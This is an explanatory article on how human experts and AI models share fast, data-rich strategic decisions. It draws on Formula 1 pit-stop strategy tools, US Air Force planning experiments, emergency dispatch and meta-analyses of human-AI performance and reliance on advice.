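# Human experts and AI models in fast, data-rich strategic decisions: dividing the work and assigning credit and blame

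## What happens in a fast, data-rich strategic decision?

In a fast, data-rich strategic decision, a person has to choose within seconds or minutes, while opponents or events keep changing the situation and more information arrives than anyone could read in that time. A computer model usually processes the information first and proposes an action, which the person accepts or rejects. Racing teams, military headquarters and emergency dispatch centres all make decisions of this kind. Formula 1 motor racing is convenient for studying them because every race produces a detailed timing record and a result the same afternoon.

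Around twenty cars start a Formula 1 race and cover roughly 300 kilometres. Their tyres lose grip with use. In a dry race each driver has to use at least two of the three tyre compounds on offer, so every car has to stop at least once. The soft compound is the fastest and wears out soonest, the hard is the slowest and lasts longest, and the medium is in between. The crew changes four tyres in two to two and a half seconds, but the car must also drive through the pit lane, the service road beside the track, under a low speed limit. Ferreira (2026), in *Optimization of Pit Stop Strategies in Formula 1*, puts the total time lost at 20 to 30 seconds. Race strategy is mostly a matter of choosing when to stop.

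### One call, from data to action

Suppose an accident leaves debris on the track. Officials send out the safety car, which leads the field slowly while marshals clear up, and nobody may overtake. Because every rival is driving slowly, a car loses much less time than usual by making a pit stop, and each team must decide at once whether to stop its cars. The team already has the data. Mercedes' *What Goes into F1 Strategy?* describes thousands of samples a second flowing into the team's strategy tools from its own cars and its competitors'. A forecast on the strategist's screen shows where the car would rejoin. The strategist says yes or no over the intercom, the race engineer tells the driver, and the driver enters the pit lane or stays out, while the crew stands ready with a set of tyres. Randeep Singh, head of race strategy at McLaren, says that a team sometimes has only a few seconds to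 decide for both cars.

Sometimes a team has very little time to decide. At the 2018 Chinese Grand Prix, the safety car came out just as Red Bull's two drivers were approaching the pit entry. Both came in, and Daniel Ricciardo, who had been fifth and 13 seconds behind the leader, went on to win. Will Courtenay, then Red Bull's head of race strategy, told Youson in *The insider's guide to… F1 strategists* that nobody gave an order at that moment. The team had made the call perhaps five laps earlier, and the drivers knew to stop if they saw a safety car warning. Courtenay thought the lack of time may even have helped, since a whole lap to reconsider might have led the team to hedge by bringing in only one car.

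Teams call this arrangement a safety car window. Strategists at Mercedes keep working out what they would do if the safety car appeared two, three or five laps later. If it does appear, a driver who has been told the window is open may pit without asking again. According to Formula 1's *Anatomy of a pit stop*, skipping that exchange saves a second or two of radio dialogue, which matters when the car is close to the pit entry. The team still goes through every step from data to action, but it completes most of them before the safety car appears.

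### What sets these decisions apart

Four features define a fast, data-rich strategic decision. One is a short deadline that the person deciding does not control. In Formula 1, for example, a car that has passed the pit entry cannot stop until the next lap. Another is more data than anyone can read. Many teams use the RaceWatch platform to follow races, and Autosport's *Inside the strategy system that's won 20 F1 world championships* reports that teams draw on roughly 200 channels of video, audio and data.

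Another feature of these decisions is that opponents respond or events change the situation. Singh told Youson that McLaren can model a race very well as long as its car is alone on the track, which it never is in a race. For instance, a team may try an undercut, stopping a lap or two before the car ahead to gain time on fresh tyres and come out in front when that car stops. The rival can respond by stopping immediately. In other settings, a fire may spread, or a second emergency call may come in from the street where the last free ambulance has just gone.

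Finally, the result depends partly on chance. Ruth Buscombe, a strategist at Alfa Romeo when Youson wrote, compares the job to poker. In Buscombe's view, a team that acts on an outcome with an 80 per cent likelihood has made a good decision, and is unlucky if that outcome doesn't happen.

Slow strategic decisions share some of these features but not the deadline. Formula 1 teams make many of them. Youson describes teams choosing tyres for distant races more than three months ahead, with time to collect more data, run the model again and argue about the answer. In high-frequency trading, a program places and cancels orders in thousandths of a second or less, so no person can consider any single order. People set the limits beforehand and switch the program off if it goes wrong. Fast strategic decisions fall between the two. A person has long enough to accept or reject a recommendation but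 rarely long enough to check the working behind it. Most of the difficulties of dividing work between experts and models in this field come from this lack of time to check.

In *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, Méndez and Thraves (2026) see the same structure in vehicle dispatching, the repair of disrupted transport timetables and industrial control rooms, where operators also have to interpret a recommendation quickly and may have little chance to revise their decisions.

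### Ten seconds, worked through

In an illustrative example, a pit stop loses the car 22 seconds at racing speed and 12 seconds behind the safety car. The car still has to make its one compulsory stop, which the team had planned for eight laps from now. Stopping at once saves 10 seconds, if nothing else changes.

A second safety car might come out in time for the planned stop, in which case waiting would lose no time. If the probability of that is p, the expected saving from stopping now is 10 × (1 − p) seconds. Ferreira gives 47 per cent as the chance of a safety car in a race. If that chance is spread evenly over fifty laps, it is about 10 per cent for any stretch of eight, so the expected saving is about 9 seconds. The new tyres must also last eight laps longer than planned, which might lose 3 seconds by the finish and reduce the saving to about 6.

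Track position, the car's place in the queue, is harder to value. Rivals who stay out move ahead. The car may regain those places if they still have to make their own stop at the full 22 seconds, but until then it is stuck in a field that the safety car has bunched together. If it loses half a second a lap behind slower cars, the remaining 6 seconds of the saving are gone after twelve laps. Stopping is the better choice at a circuit where drivers overtake easily, but at Monaco, where they hardly can, the saving may be worth less than the places. The calculation is different for a car that has already made its compulsory stop, because it would lose 12 seconds to get fresher tyres that it could do without. The arithmetic fits Singh's rule of thumb that a team about to stop anyway nearly always takes the chance, while many of the other cases are more subtle.

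Even the 12-second saving is an estimate. Méndez and Thraves found that the time lost by stopping during a caution period was 59 to 69 per cent of the normal loss at the eight circuits they studied. *Pitwall* (Santillana, 2026) uses about 45 per cent for a full safety car. If the normal loss is 22 seconds, the saving ranges from 7 to 12 seconds, and for some cars that difference would reverse the decision.

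### From timing data to a ranking of options

Nobody can do this calculation for some twenty cars in a few seconds, so teams use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer plays out the rest of the race many times, drawing chance events at random each time, and counts how often each option turns out well. Teams keep their own tools secret, but *Pitwall* describes a comparable system that Santillana built on the official live timing stream and ran during the 2026 Austrian and British Grands Prix.

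The process starts with the state of the race. Pitwall takes in the timing stream about once a second and works out each car's position, its gap to the others, its compound, the age of its tyres and whether a safety car is out. A lap-time model then predicts how fast each car will go:

*lap time = b + d·a + s·max(0, a − k) + noise*

Here *b* is the basic lap time on a given compound, *a* is the age of the tyres in laps and *d* is the time lost for each lap of age. Some tyres lose grip abruptly at age *k*, which engineers call the cliff, and every lap beyond it adds a further *s* seconds.

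Fitting these quantities to past races is not straightforward, because a car speeds up as it burns fuel and gets lighter, so the raw data can suggest that tyres improve with age. Santillana tested a planning program that used such data without correcting it. In 90.5 per cent of 42 past races, the program recommended running a set of tyres for longer than any real car had managed. Adding the tyre cliff and a cap on stint length, both taken from earlier seasons, cut this to 50 per cent. It fell to zero only when the caps used each circuit's full history.

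Each simulated race also has its own random safety cars, breakdowns and small variations in lap time. In Pitwall, rivals follow whatever plan is quickest for them, and a faster car can pass only if its advantage is large enough for that circuit. RaceWatch models drivers in more detail. Gareth Griffith of Catapult, the company behind RaceWatch, told Autosport that its models account for differences in drivers' overtaking ability, consistency and likelihood of making a mistake.

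Pitwall then compares four options: stop now, stop in one lap, stop in two, or stay out until the stop already planned. It simulates 2,000 continuations of the race for each option, using the same random events for all four. Otherwise, one option might rank higher only because its random events were more favourable. Pitwall ranks the options by how often the car beats its nearest rival. If the car did so in 1,240 of the 2,000 races after stopping now and in 1,080 after staying out (again, invented numbers), the screen would show 62 per cent against 54, and stopping now would rank first.

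These percentages are less certain than they look. Pitwall prints an interval around each one, but Santillana notes that the interval covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations. Running more simulations narrows the interval but doesn't correct a mistaken tyre model.

### A policy learned in advance

Repeated simulation also requires a team to think up candidate strategies and then wait for the results, and strategies fixed in advance cannot adapt to what happens in the race (Thomas, Russo and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*). The paper's alternative, RSRL (Race Strategy Reinforcement Learning), began at Imperial College London in collaboration with the Mercedes team. Antonio Rago, who leads the work, has since moved to King's College London, and the model is now usually presented as King's work.

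RSRL learned through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. It chose one car's strategy in races on Mercedes' own simulator. On every lap it could carry on or stop for soft, medium or hard tyres. Its inputs included the share of the race completed, the wear on its tyres, the compounds still available, the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, and whether a safety car was out. The researchers awarded 1 point for an ordinary lap and deducted 10 for each stop beyond the compulsory one and 1,000 for breaking the tyre rules. At the finish they awarded 100 times the championship points for that position, so a win earned 2,500. A neural network gradually learned from these rewards to estimate how much reward each choice would lead to in a given situation.

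The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the car might be in. During a race, the network scores the four choices in a single step and recommends the one with the highest score. The thousands of simulated races still take place, but before the real one. The models learned some tactics that nobody had programmed. King's College London's *AI-driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* (2026) reports convincing evidence that the undercut was one of them.

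In the main test, RSRL chose the strategy for Lewis Hamilton's Mercedes in a simulated 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix. The car's pace corresponded to an average finishing position of 5.5. Over 1,920 simulated races, RSRL finished in position 5.33 on average. A baseline that picked at random among the strategies published on the Formula 1 website before the race averaged 5.63, and Mercedes' existing strategy model averaged 5.86. The gain of about 0.3 places over the random baseline is worth having in a sport with such small margins. Thomas and colleagues add that chance and the car's fixed pace limit what any strategy can achieve.

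The gain, however, came in simulated races, run in the same simulator used to train the model. The version that scored 5.33 had also trained on Bahrain alone. Another version, trained on nine circuits, averaged 6.45 at Bahrain, worse than both baselines, and 5.88 across fourteen circuits, against 5.39 for Mercedes' model. A version trained only on the Japanese circuit did worst where conditions were unfamiliar. In Abu Dhabi, its typical plan made three stops within about four laps, and it finished 8.5 places behind Mercedes' model on average. The test supports the claim that a learned policy can match or beat established methods on a circuit it has practised, but the Bahrain figures don't show whether it would do so in a real race.

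Another weak point is that the rivals in Pitwall do not react to the move under study. Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, trained agents by having them race one another, so each learned to adjust to its competitor's moves. Méndez and Thraves note that these agents were tested in duels at a single circuit, with no safety cars or other chance interruptions.

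Simulation and learned policies can also be combined. Méndez and Thraves trained their own policy and used it inside a Monte Carlo simulation. For each possible choice on the current lap, the program fixes that choice, uses the policy to make all the later ones, and repeats this 500 times. They applied it to lap 7 of the 2024 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, when a safety car came out, with the policy taking Lando Norris's place. The car was sixth, on soft tyres seven laps old.

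| Choice on lap 7 | Average championship points, compared with the best choice |
|---|---|
| Stop for medium tyres | Best choice (12.13 points) |
| Stop for hard tyres | 0.54 fewer (± 0.33) |
| Stop for soft tyres | 2.05 fewer (± 0.40) |
| Stay out | 2.23 fewer (± 0.46) |

A ranking like this is more useful than an instruction to stop for mediums. It shows that hard tyres are nearly as good, so a strategist with some reason to prefer them gives up little, and that staying out is much worse. Staying out is worse because a pit stop loses less time under the safety car. In about 70 per cent of the simulated races in which the car stayed out, the policy delayed its stop until the second half of the race, when it would usually lose the full time of a normal stop.

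In all these systems, the recommendation is the action the model proposes. It may come with a probability, as in Pitwall, or a reason. On lap 10 at Bahrain, for example, RSRL recommended staying out, with the explanation that it would have recommended soft tyres if the car had completed about four and a half more laps.

### What the inputs leave out

In the illustrative example, stopping now would save the car 10 seconds. The driver might then report drops of rain at the far end of the circuit, while the data on the screen stayed the same. If the rain sets in, every car will need tyres with a tread. The car would lose 12 seconds by stopping now for dry tyres and another 22 by stopping for wet ones once racing had resumed, or 34 in all. If it stayed out until the rain arrived, it would lose only 22. Stopping now would therefore lose 12 seconds instead of saving 10.

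RSRL has no input for weather and can choose only among the three dry tyres. Pitwall does not advise on races that are part wet and part dry. *A simulation framework for Formula 1 race strategy based on pit-stop optimization*, by Avella, Borruso and colleagues, computes a complete strategy in tenths of a second but leaves out rain and safety cars on the grounds that these call for human judgment in real time. These are among the occasions when a team most wants help. Mercedes counts changeable weather among the hardest calls its strategists face.

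The driver's message gives the strategist private information, meaning relevant facts that the expert has and the model does not. Méndez and Thraves list weather forecasts, worries about the machinery and instructions from the head of the team. Faults in other cars matter too. Late in the 2026 British Grand Prix, part of the wheel assembly came loose on the championship leader's car. Pitwall had only the timing stream, which shows a fault only once the car slows down. With the front-runners also making their pit stops, on lap 40 it gave one driver a 96.2 per cent chance of winning, and on lap 41 it gave another driver 92.2 per cent, but a third driver won.

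Models also go wrong because of the data they do have. Earlier in the same race, Pitwall gave an 89.1 per cent chance of victory to a car in 21st place, more than 75 seconds behind the leader. Its tyre estimates came from the previous year's wet race at the circuit and made hard tyres look 14 seconds a lap slower than mediums. According to those estimates, the car would have overtaken the whole field after a change of tyres. Anyone who follows racing would have dismissed the prediction at a glance, but an error of a few seconds would not be so easy to spot.

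### Who does what

Five roles recur in these decisions, though one person may fill several. The model builder designs the model and chooses its data. The analyst runs it during the event and interprets the output. The decider is the person or system whose choice takes effect unless someone stops it. A reviewer checks a recommendation and may reject it before it takes effect. Someone then carries out the order.

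In Formula 1, the builders are a team's own engineers and outside suppliers such as Catapult. Some analysts work at the track and others at the factory. Singh described a group of four at McLaren, with one strategist for each car, another who studied competitors, and Singh in charge. Engineers at Williams have begun using Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to search race data by asking questions in plain language, though Gadget's *Williams puts AI in the F1 pit* reports that it does not decide when to stop. The decider is usually the senior strategist. At Mercedes, the head of the team and the race engineers join the discussion over the intercom and act as reviewers whenever they have the power and the time to object. The driver and the pit crew carry out the order. These roles can shift during a race, and a team may leave the decision to the driver when it wants to make a set of tyres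 last as long as possible.

Military planning spreads the same roles along a chain of command. A contractor or a defence software office builds the model, and intelligence and operations officers run it and interpret the results. The commander decides, often after a legal adviser has reviewed the proposed action, and a unit in the field carries it out. When a model proposes targets, the roles are the same but the pace is much faster. In emergency dispatch, a software supplier builds a model that may suggest how urgent a call is and which ambulance to send. The call-taker does the analyst's work of questioning the caller and entering the answers. A dispatcher decides, a supervisor or a clinician in the control room may review the choice, and the ambulance crew carries it out. In a small control room, one person may be both call-taker and dispatcher, with nobody free to review the choice.

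### Following, overriding and the two loops

A person who has a model's recommendation can follow it or override it, which means deciding to act against it. Red Bull's strategists had that choice at Monza in 2025. Mee (2026) reports in *Red Bull explains how AI is influencing its F1 race strategy* that they followed an AI agent's advice against their own view.

Either response can be a mistake. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, as Mercedes did at Monaco in 2015. Hamilton was leading when the safety car came out, and the team believed he had the 12-second gap he needed to change tyres and keep the lead. Team boss Toto Wolff later explained, in a statement quoted in F1i's *Assisting an F1 team … from a distance*, that the system had shown the gap was there but was wrong. Hamilton stopped and lost a race he had seemed certain to win. The number did not look absurd, unlike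 the one in the case of the car in 21st place, and the team had hardly any time to question it.

Under-reliance is the reverse error of rejecting a correct recommendation. A strategist who keeps a car out because a sound forecast seems too good to be true gives up the 10 seconds. This error is harder to spot afterwards because nobody sees the race that would have followed. The definitions depend on what counts as a wrong recommendation. The Monaco case is easy to classify because the system got a fact wrong. When a recommendation rests on a probability, as in Buscombe's 80 per cent example, a bad result alone does not show that the recommendation was mistaken.

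A system has a human in the loop if nothing happens until a person approves it, which makes the person the decider. If the human is on the loop instead, the system's choice takes effect unless a person stops it in time, so the system is the decider and the person is a reviewer. The pit-stop models described here all keep a human in the loop. Méndez and Thraves, for example, intend theirs to show the strategist the likely results of each choice and let them decide. An open safety car window is closer to having a human on the loop, although everyone involved is human. The driver will come in when the warning appears unless the strategist changes their mind and says so before the car reaches the pit entry.

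## Who decides better: the expert, the model or the two together?

Whether a person should make the decision or only review the model's depends partly on who is right more often. A person working with a model shows augmentation if the two together do better than the person alone, and synergy if they do better than either alone.

Suppose a strategist makes the right call in 60 races out of 100, the model alone would be right in 75, and the strategist using the model is right in 70. This is augmentation, because the strategist makes ten more right calls with the model's help. It is not synergy, because always following the model would have produced five more. A team that only compares its strategists' results before and after installing the model will notice the improvement but miss this shortfall.

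### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covered 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Many of the experiments tested several versions of a set-up, which gave 370 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance.

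The experiments used different yardsticks. One might count correct diagnoses and another the error in a sales forecast. To pool them, the researchers converted every difference to a common unit, Hedges' g:

*g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means that one group averaged 5 points more than the other. The full formula shrinks g slightly when samples are small.

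On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, which would be 6.4 points on that test) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, or 2.3 points). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second difference runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives detecting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples. Pit calls and the choice of an ambulance are also decisions of this kind. In tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, g was +0.19, but that figure rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

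Whether people or the AI were better on their own mattered even more. The combination beat both when people alone beat the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI alone beat people (g = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both results. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people managed 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference.

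These results may not carry over directly to a racing strategist or a dispatcher. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people recruited online. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, whereas a professional has had years of practice and feedback. However, in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a strategist does with a pit-stop model.

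### Whether newer AI changes the result

Some evidence suggested that the losses would disappear as AI improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set.

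| | Experiments of 2020 to 2023, mostly older kinds of AI | Generative AI, up to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern holds, and the shortfall is if anything slightly larger. It shrinks to −0.20 when the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments are excluded. Errors by the agents could weaken this result. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's model check 30 more, but they regard this as a sanity check, not proof of accuracy.

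The second row of the 2026 results rests on only 171 effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, nobody can tell whether involving a person helped or hurt. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes months to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best available now. Better models would not necessarily remove the shortfall, because combinations in the earlier data fell short specifically when the AI was stronger than the person, and stronger models make that situation more common.

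Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular control room, because results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler identified 24 factors that affect how well people and AI work together in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, and many of these factors also affect one another. A team that wants to know whether its own strategists add to its own model has to test the strategists alone, the model alone and the two together.

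### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has run tests that come much closer to a fast strategic decision. DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, try them on simulated problems. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, each experiment in 2025 covered a different step. DASH 1 covered which actions are possible and permissible against a target, DASH 2 covered which weapon to use, and DASH 3 covered complete plans, known as courses of action.

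In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and one military team built the tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working without them, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and officials believed one correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

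Reports differ on how much faster the software was. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude said that the operators took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. By his figures the software was 120 times faster, or 400 times faster in plans per second, the measure used in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

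The general also said that some of the machines' plans were not viable. The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave an example in which the software might match a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks sensible unless the person reviewing it checks the weather and knows how the sensor works. The error is more like the false gap at Monaco than the prediction that a car in 21st place would win.

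DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley's official article of January 2026, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

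The experiment proves less than the gap between 48 and 97 per cent suggests. The Air Force compared the best of several tools with the human plans as a whole, but the best crew may also have scored well above 48 per cent. The Air Force also judged the plans itself, and it has not published how many it judged, what made a plan viable, how the other tools scored on average, or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

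Ohlund offered further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and people forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The software didn't have this problem, but the company behind the winning tool had first reworked the spreadsheets and text into a form its algorithm could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

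Weather is another reason for caution. The general's example from DASH 2 involved weather, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it, so staff added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. A tool that chose an infrared weapon under cloud might therefore not have been marked down for that choice.

DASH 3 supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a well-prepared tool can plan better than a stressed crew when both get the same briefing on an unfamiliar problem. The published percentages describe people and machines separately, so they don't show whether people using the tools planned better than people alone or tools alone. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machines' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people could improve them, though the Air Force has given no figure for how much.

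Later experiments have not supplied one. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools, and a captain said that a crew could complete five or six tasks in the time that one task had taken a week earlier. The crew had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the gain, and *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop) reported that the analysis was still under way. Henley's official account of the next DASH, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, likewise describes faster decisions and a lighter mental load but gives no accuracy figures.

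### Why two good judges may not add up

Even when an expert and a model are both usually right, their joint decisions may be no more accurate than those of the better of the two alone. For example, in 100 decisions, the expert alone might be right 70 times and the model alone 80 times. In the first table, the expert is also wrong in every case the model gets wrong.

| Same mistakes | Model right | Model wrong |
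|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 70 | 0 |
| **Expert wrong** | 10 | 20 |

Here the best possible score for the pair is 80. The expert never knows better than the model, so every override does harm. In the 20 cases where both are wrong, the model's agreement may even reassure the expert.

In the second table, the expert and the model are exactly as accurate as before, but they never go wrong together.

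| Different mistakes | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert right** | 50 | 20 |
| **Expert wrong** | 30 | 0 |

Now either the expert or the model is right in every case, so an expert who always chose the right answer would score 100. No one can do that, and the expert still has to choose between the two answers in the 50 cases where they differ. Tossing a coin would get 25 of them right on average, for a total of 75, which is worse than the model alone. To beat the model's 80, the expert has to choose correctly in more than 30 of the 50, or 60 per cent. Choosing correctly in 80 per cent of them would bring the total to 90.

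Synergy therefore needs different errors and also a way to tell who is right. The share of disagreements that the expert must settle correctly is

*cases that only the stronger one gets right ÷ cases that exactly one of them gets right*

If an expert and a model are equally accurate, the expert must settle 50 per cent of their disagreements correctly to do as well as either alone. That share rises steeply as one becomes more accurate than the other. If the model were right 95 times in 100, the expert 70 times, and their errors were independent, the expert would have to settle about 89 per cent of disagreements correctly to match the model. Nearly all of those choices would be for the model, and the expert would still have to pick out the few cases where it was wrong.

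The same arithmetic gives rough figures for the hotel reviews and the birds, if we assume that people's errors and the AI's were unrelated. Among the reviews that only one of them would have got right, people working with the AI found the right answer about 60 per cent of the time. They needed 69 per cent to match the better of the two working alone. With the birds, they needed 61 per cent and reached about 86. People knew more about the birds than about the reviews, and they used that knowledge to tell when the AI was wrong.

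A race strategist who forms a view by reading the model's forecast will tend to repeat the model's mistakes. Information the model lacks helps in two ways. A driver's report of rain, for example, makes the strategist's errors different from the model's. It also shows the strategist whether to trust the forecast or their own view, provided they know that the model has no input for weather.

Without such an obvious signal, people have to learn from experience when the model is reliable. Berger and colleagues found only 10 papers out of 74 in which participants learned the correct answer after responding. Synergy was slightly positive in those studies (g = 0.12) and slightly negative in the others (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a clear loss in studies without feedback (−0.31) and a probable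 gain in studies with it (0.30). The gain is based on 24 effect sizes, and no experiment had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Still, it makes sense that explanations are more useful to people who have seen which earlier ones turned out to be sound.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

An expert who has only a few seconds to decide relies mostly on intuition. Psychologists disagreed for decades about how much that intuition is worth. Gary Klein studied fireground commanders, who direct crews at a fire, and found that they usually considered a single option. They recognised the type of fire, thought of a response that fitted, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Daniel Kahneman came from a more sceptical tradition, which began when Paul Meehl reviewed about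 20 studies in 1954. In almost every one, a simple statistical formula predicted better than the professionals, even though the professionals had more information.

A formula can be more accurate than an expert partly because it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same case, which people often don't. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

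In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) explored their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning reliable signs of what will happen next, and the person must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test did. Long-range political forecasters don't meet both conditions, and highly experienced ones did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

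A regular environment can still involve luck. In poker, for example, a skilled player makes better bets but doesn't win every hand. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their judgment, because an unfounded hunch feels the same as a sound one. Most professionals are also skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Asking whether someone is an expert is therefore too broad a question for pit calls, battle plans or emergency calls.

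Ordinary pit calls meet both conditions fairly well. Tyre wear and the time lost in a pit stop are similar from race to race, and a strategist can see within a few laps whether an undercut has worked. But the feedback can mislead, because a lucky safety car can make a poor call look good. Calls made when rain falls on only part of the circuit meet the conditions less well, because such rain is rare and differs every time, and most circuits hold only one race a year. Strategists have the best claim to override a model in this situation, more because they have information it lacks than because they have practised. Models also need practice, as results for the learned policy RSRL on unfamiliar circuits showed.

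Battle planning is a weaker case. Flight times, fuel use and missile ranges are regular, and Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as an uncertain environment in which skill still helps. But the skill is hard to learn, because real battles are rare, enemies try to mislead, and planners get most of their practice in exercises, where they learn what scores well with the umpires or in the simulator. The crews in DASH 3 had hardly any relevant practice. They were battle managers who had spent their careers directing aircraft, and they were now working with ships, satellites and jammers. Their 48 per cent is a fair measure of how people perform outside their expertise, but a poor guide to how these crews would do on familiar air operations.

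An emergency call involves at least two judgments. The call-taker estimates how ill the patient is, using valid cues such as the sound of the patient's breathing, and gets plenty of practice in a busy control room. But the call-taker hands the case on within minutes and may never learn the diagnosis, so years of experience can add confidence without adding accuracy. The dispatcher who chooses an ambulance gets better feedback, because the screen soon shows when the crew arrived and whether the next call had to wait. Reporting hospital diagnoses back to call-takers could give them the feedback they lack and show them when the model's estimate of urgency was better than their own.

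## What does time pressure do to reliance on a model?

A person who is short of time may accept a recommendation because there is no time to question it, or reject it because there is no time to take it in. Experiments have produced both results. To compare them, researchers need a measure of how far advice moves people, and the usual one is the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

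Suppose a strategist thinks a set of tyres will last another 10 laps, and the model then predicts 20. If the strategist settles on 16, the weight of advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.6. Staying at 10 would give 0, and adopting the model's 20 would give 1. The value is negative if a person moves away from the advice, and undefined if the first estimate already matched it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites averages from earlier research of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from an algorithm, and 0.54 for family doctors using an AI to estimate the risk of cancer.

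High reliance is not in itself over-reliance. If the tyres do last 20 laps, the strategist who settled on 16 moved too little. If they last only 10, the same strategist moved too far. Over many decisions, the best weight depends on how accurate each side is. When the two sets of errors are unrelated and neither side leans consistently high or low, the weight that keeps the final error smallest is

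*best weight = own error² ÷ (own error² + model's error²)*

where "error" means the typical size of a miss. Two equally accurate estimates deserve a weight of 0.5. If the strategist is typically wrong by four laps and the model by two, the best weight is 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, and a weight of 0.6 would be too low. Since hurrying usually makes people less accurate, a sensible person would rely on the model more when time is short. A rise in reliance under time pressure is therefore not enough to show that people are using the model badly.

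### When the advice is there from the start

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them fully qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The participants' weight of advice, measured with a variant that always falls between 0 and 1, averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

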